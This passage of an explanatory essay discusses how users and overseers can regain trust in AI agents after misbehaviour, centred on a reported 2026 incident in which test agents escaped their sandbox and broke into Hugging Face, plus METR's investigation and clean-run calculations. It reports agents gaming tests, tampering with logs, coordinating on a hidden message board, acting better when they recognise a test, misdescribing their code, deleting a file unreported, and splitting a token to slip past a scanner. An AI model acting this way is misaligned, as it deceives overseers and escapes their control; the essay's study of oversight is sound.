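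An admission can be useful without remorse, just as a smoke alarm is good evidence of a fire because it sounds more often when there is one. OpenAI's results suggest that training can make a model's confessions similarly reliable, at least about some kinds of misbehaviour. The user can therefore agree that her agent can't apologise and still use its list of changed files to find the three wrong dates. But the agent can't accept the blame or commit to reform. If anyone can, it is the people who trained the model and can change it.

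## What a developer's explanation and repairs are worth

Unlike the agent, the developer of the delivery-date agent can retrain the model, delay a product or pay for an inquiry, and it may lose customers or a lawsuit if its account turns out to be false. It also has more reason than the agent to make the fault sound small. As with the agent, the developer's words and actions should raise trust only if they are more probable when it has fixed the fault than when it hasn't.

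### Seven signals, from easiest to hardest to fake

The table ranks what developers offer after an incident by how much a developer that had fixed nothing would have to spend, risk or reveal to make the same offer. The ranking is a judgement, and individual cases can differ from it.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The developer admits that something went wrong | Whether it knows why or has changed anything |
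| Explanation | One account fits the facts the developer has published | Facts it left out, and other accounts that fit equally well |
| Named cause | The developer has made a claim that others may be able to test | Whether this was the main cause, and whether removing it is enough |
| Released transcript | What the model did and wrote in one run | How typical the run was, since the developer chose it |
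| Costly pause | The developer gave up time or money | Whether the time produced a repair |
| Fix others can test | Whether the old failure returns when people try to provoke it | Failures nobody tries to provoke, and whether the model recognised the test |
| Outside investigation with free scope | What people without a stake conclude from evidence they chose | Whether the developer acts on the findings |

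Free scope means that the investigators choose the questions, the period and the evidence, and publish what they find.

Evidence can be hard to fake and still be little help in predicting how a system will handle a user's next job. A genuine transcript may establish what happened in one run, but not how the next version will behave. If the developer announces that its new version no longer edits tests, the user can learn more by trying it on a copy of her own project than from knowing that the developer paused training for a month.

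In February 2025, for example, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an AI system that rewrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. It claimed that many of the rewritten kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common versions. Outside programmers ran the published kernels and found that one was about three times slower. Sakana then explained that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, said it had tightened the evaluation, and promised to revise its paper.

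Sakana's apology was less useful than its release of the code, which let outsiders find the fault, confirm the cause and measure the kernels again. Because outsiders found the fault first, the correction is weak evidence that Sakana would have caught the gaming by itself.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

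Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

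OpenAI kept that promise on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post it published with the report, calls cheating on the test "a primary driver" of the incident. The post also names three other causes: agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, and took on one another's goals.

Some of the evidence for these causes is quite specific. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

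(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This fits the claim that impossible tasks made agents more likely to cheat. Part of the effect may be due to working time, since agents that worked longer were also more likely to find the message board.

OpenAI also admitted that its own training had rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke through to the original, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The admission is more credible than most explanations because it makes the company look worse. By contrast, describing the incident in its technical report as "an outlier scenario" did not make OpenAI look worse, and the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents.

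Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the technical report omitted the prompt, which readers need to judge whether the instructions were to blame. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, although OpenAI's accompanying post did quote some.

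The report disclosed more about missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made some repairs and resumed security tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

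### The pause and the repairs

OpenAI paused training for two weeks from late July. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tried smaller runs and gathered evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI cited significant costs and delays but gave no figure.

Pausing sets a developer back against its competitors, so OpenAI's pause shows that it took the problem seriously. The pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI repaired the fault, because a company facing angry customers and governments might pause whether or not it knew how to fix the problem, just as an unreliable firm may pay for a coupon if it has enough to gain. Outsiders also can't easily confirm what a developer has stopped, so they partly rely on its word that it gave anything up.

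The new monitoring is closer to a repair. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the chain of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, which made this incident easier to catch than a new one would be.

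An alert is also useless if people let the run continue, as they did on 27 June because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Under its new 30-minute rule, OpenAI expects responders who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so uncertainty is now enough reason to stop. The rule works only if the monitor rates the alert as severe and staff comply even when a pause is inconvenient. OpenAI could give outsiders more reason to trust the rule by publishing how many severe alerts staff received and how often they paused the activity in time.

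Rewarding a model for stopping safely targets the gaming most directly. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward the model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping when necessary. This could weaken the habit that training had strengthened, whereas monitors and barriers only catch or contain it. But a model might also learn to give up on difficult tasks it could have solved, as Anthropic suspected one version of Mythos 5 had done.

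Outsiders can test this repair in released models. In their audit, Luo and colleagues found that gaming fell sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the new rewards caused the change.

Another OpenAI finding may matter more to customers. In its experiments, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products. The agents in the July incident had neither. Customers can therefore reasonably trust the product more than the incident alone would suggest, but only while those controls are in place, because they restrain the model without changing what it learned.

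On 20 September, an agent working on a search task got past the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures in August, and that it suggests these repairs were insufficient.

The monitoring seems to have done better than the barriers. In July, agents regained internet access on the 8th, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until the 19th. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected the escape, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This is better evidence for the monitors than the retrospective test, although it comes from OpenAI's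 own account and may be incomplete. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

By November, OpenAI no longer presented isolation as sufficient. It now reports that its system automatically pauses the work when a research model reaches the internet, and that staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. It also has teams of its own models try to escape. Outsiders can test these claims only if OpenAI gives them access.

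### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the main message board.

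OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in at Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR found a different main motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's accompanying post partly supports this account, and adds that its version of the test never made this check. A repair that hid the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

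The two reports also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI stated that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found altered records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, though all the alterations appeared to be small experiments. OpenAI and METR may mean different logs, but an overseer who relies on such records would want to know whether they do. METR also provided some details about the prompt that OpenAI had left out. The prompt told agents to use only the intended method and warned that other methods would fail, so unclear wording is a poor excuse for the cheating.

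The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal METR had recently published for investigating such incidents. The table compares that proposal with what METR and Redwood could do at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
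| Read complete transcripts | They read most of the activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | They spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for the cause | Out of scope |
| Assess whether the planned repairs address the cause | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | They had six days |

OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first warnings in May and the later attack on its own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR states that, apart from cases noted in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

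In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, critics thought these terms too narrow. One commenter objected that the team was far too small and could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Another argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

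The investigators stated many of the same limits. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. They also acknowledged that they wanted companies to stay willing to invite investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

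The critics are right about the repairs. The investigators had no mandate to examine them, so customers can't learn from the report whether OpenAI has fixed anything. But the report is considerably better evidence of what happened in one week of July than the critics allow. It contradicts OpenAI on the motive, describes tampering that OpenAI played down, and relies on raw reasoning that the company would normally keep private. OpenAI's control matters less for these findings than for the questions that nobody could ask.

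### Incidents that outsiders find first

A developer that chooses which incidents to publish can look candid while leaving out the worst. Outside researchers published the wiki incident on 4 September 2026. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six more cases. Voluntary disclosure can include events that left no trace outside the company. The outside researchers' report has a different value because the developer had no say in whether the incident became public.

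The timing also makes it hard to judge how voluntary OpenAI's disclosures were. Once outsiders start finding incidents, even a secretive company has reason to publish the rest before someone else does. A reporting framework is better evidence if the company follows it when nobody is close to finding out. In November, OpenAI added that employees can flag incidents for possible publication. Disagreements go to its internal Safety Advisory Group, so the final decision stays inside the company.

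Telling the public about a breach is also different from telling the victim. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, says OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach in the country's national health-care system 84 days after it happened. By then the company was reviewing its agents' logs back to January. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state counts as at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments.

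Comparing the two kinds of disclosure can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose a developer has listed 40 incidents and outsiders, searching separately, find 10, of which 8 were already on the list. The developer seems to have found about 80% of all incidents, so the total would be:

40 / 0.80 = 50

The two searches found 42 incidents between them, which leaves about eight that nobody has found. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that outsiders spot easily are usually easy for the developer to spot too. If only two of the 10 incidents outsiders found had been on the developer's list, the estimated total would be 200. These numbers are invented, but they show why a user should care less about how many incidents a developer discloses than about how often outsiders find ones it missed.

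Outsiders can also confirm a disclosure. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) recounts how a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified the malicious package that Anthropic's model had published. Anthropic had disclosed the incident on 30 July, and the package gave outsiders independent evidence of it.

### Anthropic's searches and its agreement with METR

Anthropic began searching its own records in response to OpenAI's disclosure and published three incidents nine days after that disclosure. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search before the investigation had begun.

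The much wider search that followed found nothing else as serious. It is stronger evidence than the first because it could easily have turned up more bad news. But Anthropic chose the search method and relied on Claude for much of the reading. Anthropic also found with Mythos 5 that a monitor can be convinced by a model's reasoning that nothing is real. OpenAI's monitors also read what the model writes, which is a reason to be cautious about them too.

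Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 run that worried it most, rather than a flattering one. Anyone can now use it to check the company's revised diagnosis, which blames the model more than the July version did. But they can't repeat most of the experiments behind the diagnosis without access to the same model.

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, with the option to extend. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms come much closer to allowing an unrestricted investigation than the six days at OpenAI did.

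Wider access doesn't satisfy Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

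Investigators may also see more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

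### Outside auditors

Outside scrutiny may soon depend less on whether a company has recently had embarrassing incidents. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The update also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

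METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says it is giving outsiders this access because it can't publish all the relevant evidence, some of which is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

Hiring an auditor is fairly weak evidence of repair, since a company that had repaired nothing could also hire one. The contract terms are more informative, especially whether the auditor can choose which records to read, publish an unfavourable finding without permission, and keep its position afterwards.

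## Returning to reliance in steps

A user who has caught the delivery-date agent editing tests may still want its help, because it does most jobs faster than she can. She can return to relying on it in stages:

1. Close the loophole the agent used.
2. Check all of its work.
3. Test it on tasks where gaming is possible.
4. Decide what would make her restrict it again.
5. Stop checking the jobs where a missed case would cost least, then move on to costlier ones.

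### After an ordinary error

The holiday mistake calls for much less. The user can give the agent a calendar of public holidays, then ask it for dates she has already worked out, including several for holidays that fall on a weekend. If two of the agent's last 11 date jobs failed, nine correct ones would bring the expected failure rate down from 18% to the 10% she started with:

2 / (11 + 9) = 10%

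She can stop sooner if the calendar has clearly fixed the misunderstanding. The agent has no obvious reason to calculate dates better in a test than at work, so its test results should carry over to its work. An agent that games its instructions may well behave better in a test, so regaining trust in it takes longer.

### Closing the loophole and checking the work

After an agent edits the tests, the user should restore the original test file, lock it, and keep some extra tests where the agent can't read them.

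Telling the agent not to cheat is worthwhile, but it may still cheat. When Kouremetis gave 22 models his strictest instructions, eight still passed by cheating, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the tests. An agent that finds the test file locked may also try another way to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators have caught models changing the scoring code, getting hold of an existing answer and looking up benchmark questions online. For the delivery program, the user should also protect the configuration file that controls which tests run.

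She then checks every job before using the result. A job done while the file is locked doesn't count as a clean run, because no agent can edit a locked file.

### Counting clean runs

The user has to give the agent a chance to game its instructions to learn whether it still does. She can copy the project, leave the test file editable in the copy, and ask the agent to fix a bug she already understands.

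The tasks should vary, since an agent may never game one task but often game another. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored alongside the task. It also links tasks into chains to imitate longer jobs. Some tasks should be hard enough for the agent to get stuck, and a few should have no honest solution, so that the right response is to report the problem. Anthropic added a test of that kind after its 2026 incidents. It had never before tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

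After the edited tests, there was a 76% chance that the agent was disposed to game weakly checked tasks, or odds of 60 to 19. On the same assumptions, each clean run multiplies the odds by:

0.70 / 0.995 ≈ 0.704

The user wants to return to the original 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. That means dividing the current odds by 60:

0.704ⁿ = 1/60, so n = ln 60 / −ln 0.704 ≈ 11.7

About 12 clean runs are enough to bring the probability back to 5% if the reviewer catches every case of gaming. If the reviewer catches only half, the original finding was weaker evidence, so the probability starts lower, at 61%, but getting back to 5% takes about 22 clean runs. Reviewers do miss cases, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have overlooked some attempts.

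### If the agent recognises the test

The count of 12 also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. Suppose it often recognises a test, and this cuts its gaming there from 30% to 6% while its gaming at work stays at 30%. A clean run then multiplies the odds by only 0.94 / 0.995 ≈ 0.945, and the user needs about 72 of them:

n = ln 60 / −ln 0.945 ≈ 72

An agent disposed to game would have about a 48% chance of getting through 12 of these tests without gaming. A user who stopped at 12 would believe the probability that the agent was disposed to game had fallen to 5%, when it was about 61%.

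A fivefold drop is realistic for at least one model on one task. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious shortcut planted in it. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

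The author calls these results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work, and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work that out. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. If so, 34% understates how often it would take the same shortcut in real work.

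Other results from peralice give more reason for care. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a larger set of planted traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and in most of the environments it almost never cheated. Where the graders reported cheating, they seemed wrong at first because Fable 5.2 described an honest solution, but the numbers in its description differed from those in its code. It also cheated on a public coding task whose flaws nobody had planted. A reviewer who reads only the agent's report could therefore count a gamed run as clean, and good behaviour around planted traps may not extend to accidental flaws.

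Anthropic's own audits suggest that test awareness is growing. Its researchers used tools that inspect a model's internal activity, and a judging model scored whether the audited model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this was so in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That makes it hard to interpret good news about the same model, such as the reduction in sandbox-breaking that Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. (A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent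 away from other systems.)

The user can avoid much of the problem by checking the agent on her real work. Instead of locking the test file, she keeps a copy where the agent can't reach it, gives the agent an ordinary job, and compares the test file with the copy before using the result. If the agent has edited the tests, she restores the original and has lost only some time. Because the agent has no artificial setting to recognise, each clean job should count as about as much evidence as in the first calculation. She should do this only where she can undo everything the agent might change.

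### What published scores add

Published gaming rates can help the user choose an agent as well as set her prior. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker with results for 20 models on what it describes as ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

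Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs per model, but 4.1% isn't a whole number of those runs, so there were probably more. The uncertainty is still large. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored the same as Fable 5.2. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% came from one case in 125 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 4%. The scores are weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra games less than Fable 5.2, but very strong evidence that both game less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on these tasks.

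Those ranges reflect chance, not test awareness. If Fable 5.2 had recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, and this had reduced its cheating as much as the added line did, its rate without that recognition would be about 20%:

4.1% × 34 / 7 ≈ 20%

There is no evidence that this happened, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn them in training. The calculation only shows that test awareness could matter more than the number of runs.

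Another advantage of the tracker is that its scores don't come from the models' developers. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Newer models in replays of the 2026 incidents

When a developer releases a new version after an incident, the most obvious test is to put it in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

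The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. This makes the 30% figure hard to interpret. Models that correctly identify a simulation might leave real systems alone, in which case the figure overstates the risk. But Mythos 5 also said that real systems were simulated.

The same doubt underlies AISI and Anthropic's disagreement over the replays of AISI's own incident. The newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were in a test. AISI is concerned that this awareness may explain the improvement. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to training, since biased reasoning has become less common across its released models, but it presents this as a hypothesis.

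Both explanations could be partly right. An improvement from training should carry over to real work, but one from recognising the test may not. Until someone works out how much each contributes, a user should treat a good replay as a reason to start testing the new version and still count her own clean runs.

### What should reverse the process

Before the user stops checking any of the agent's work, she should decide what would make her restrict it again. After weeks of good work, it is easy to explain away a warning, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026 when they judged that the run that triggered an alert didn't need to be stopped.

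One confirmed case of gaming on an unrecognised test multiplies the odds by 60, which cancels about 12 clean runs and puts the probability back at roughly three quarters. She should confirm the case first, because a reviewer who mislabels 0.5% of runs would wrongly accuse an honest agent at least once in 12 runs about 6% of the time, and at least once in 72 runs about 30% of the time. A sensible rule is to resume full checking as soon as a reviewer flags a run, have someone else examine it, and restart the count only if the second reviewer agrees.

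A new version of the model should also restart the count, even if its reputation is good. GPT-6 Astra gamed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding audit by Luo and colleagues, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked outsiders without permission more often in simulated security exercises, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what a customer would see. Still, it suggests that a version that has improved on one kind of task may not have improved on others.

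Permission can also expire automatically. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review that preceded wider use within the company. It argues for releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and reauthorising them periodically. For the user, this might mean that the agent's permission to work unchecked lapses every three months unless she has looked at some recent jobs.

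### When checking stops being worth the cost

Suppose a thorough check costs $15 of the user's time, and a case of gaming that she misses costs $2,000 in late deliveries and refunds. Checking pays for itself as long as the expected loss from skipping it is more than $15, so the expected rate of gaming at which it stops paying is:

15 / 2,000 = 0.75%

An agent disposed to game does so on 30% of these jobs. To keep the chance of gaming on each job below 0.75%, the probability that the agent has this disposition must fall below 0.75 / 30 = 2.5%. Starting from 76%, that takes about 14 clean runs, or about 85 if the agent recognises the tests.

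This is a stricter target than returning to the 5% she started with. At 5%, she expected gaming on 1.5% of jobs, for an average loss of $30 per job. On these numbers, she should have been checking the agent's work before the incident too.

The table repeats the calculation for cheaper and costlier jobs.

| Loss from one missed case | Checking pays above this rate of gaming | Clean runs needed | Clean runs needed if the agent recognises tests |
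|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 7.5% | 7 | 40 |
| $2,000 | 0.75% | 14 | 85 |
| $20,000 | 0.075% | 21 | 126 |

She can therefore let the agent work unchecked on a $200 job, such as a report that only her colleagues read, well before she stops checking the delivery program. The last row is the least reliable, because a rate as low as 0.075% depends heavily on the assumption that an honest agent never games a task, and 21 clean runs aren't enough to establish that.

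The calculation also assumes that a check always catches gaming. A check that catches half the cases saves half as much and is no longer worth running once the rate of gaming falls to 1.5%, which is a reason to try improving the check before dropping it.

The same calculation can use published rates. If an agent gamed the delivery jobs as often as it gamed Gray Swan's scenarios, the expected loss from an unchecked job would be $16 with GPT-6.2 Astra, $82 with Fable 5.2 and $1,256 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A $15 check would be barely worth its cost with GPT-6.2 Astra and clearly worth it with the other two.

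A few severe failures can account for most of the average loss. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, most of them not about gaming. It rates 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. Suppose the four levels of harm cost $0, $100, $2,000 and $50,000. The average would be about $2,080, and severe cases would account for more than four fifths of it. The user would therefore do well to identify the jobs that could go severely wrong, such as those that delete records or send payments, and keep checking them however many clean runs the agent has.

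### How OpenAI restarted a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real sequence of this kind. The company had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During one task, they told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead followed the task's public instructions, which said to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could. Another time, after a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later so that the scanner wouldn't see it.

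OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which the model had been doing poorly. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, since each step in the login-token episode might have looked acceptable alone. It also made the model's actions easier for staff to inspect.

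OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught, and it notes that a model doesn't always repeat its earlier actions in a replay. After this check, the company restored limited access.

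The order of these steps is sound, particularly building tests from the failures and trying the safeguards before restarting. The weakest part is that OpenAI stresses it must be able to pause or withdraw a model, but hasn't published the conditions that would lead it to do so again.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, a day before it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't show that the restart failed. The account doesn't mention Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed internal model, and it is unclear whether the unnamed model was the long-running one. The settings also differed, since METR traces the break-in to cybersecurity test runs that began on 7 July, whereas the restart concerned staff using a model for their own work under a new monitor.

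In the same account, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. By then it had already begun stopping the agents involved in the break-in. The statement may be accurate for the restarted model, but it did not cover the company's other agents.

### A procedure for an overseer

1. Stop the agent, preserve its records and contain any damage. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it.
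2. Turn the incident into a set of tests that vary the tools, the wording and the length of the task.
3. Run the tests with and without a line stating that they are tests. If the line reduces gaming, require more clean runs. If it makes no difference, the agent may be ignoring the line, or may have recognised the tests without it.
4. Replay the incident with the new safeguards on, and publish how many harmful actions they caught and missed.
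5. Name the people who can stop the agent, and write down what obliges them to do it.
6. Restore access for a small group, on work that people can undo. Widen it only after checking real jobs as well as tests.

### A procedure for a user

1. Keep copies of any tests or records the agent could alter, in a place it can't reach.
2. Give it ordinary jobs that you can undo, and look at the changed files before using the results.
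3. Count a job as clean only if the agent had a shortcut available and you looked for signs that it took it.
4. After about seven clean jobs, stop checking similar work where a missed case would cost around $200. For work where it would cost around $2,000, wait for about 14.
5. Continue to check one job in ten, chosen at random, and start again after a confirmed case of gaming or a new version of the model.

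The counts of seven and 14 come from the illustrative figures. A user whose checks cost more, or whose agent games its instructions less often, would need to recalculate them.

### The cost of distrusting too long

Checking a job costs $15, so if the user gives the agent 20 jobs a week, checking all of them costs $300 a week, or about $15,000 over a 50-week year. That is good value just after the incident, when the expected loss from an unchecked job is about $460. After 30 clean runs on tests the agent didn't recognise, the expected loss per job on the same assumptions is about five cents, far less than the cost of a check.

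Giving up the agent altogether can cost even more. Suppose each honest job saves her $100 of work, and a gamed job that she catches saves her nothing. Even when she expects gaming on 23% of jobs, using the agent and checking everything is worth:

0.77 × 100 − 15 = $62 per job

Like the people who steered the hospital robot by hand, she would also learn nothing more about how the agent performs.

Developers face a similar trade-off. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative, then adjusted them after the restart to interrupt staff less often. Filters that block dangerous requests are a different kind of safeguard. Pogorelec reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model in early tests, while Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks inconvenienced users without making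 anyone safer.
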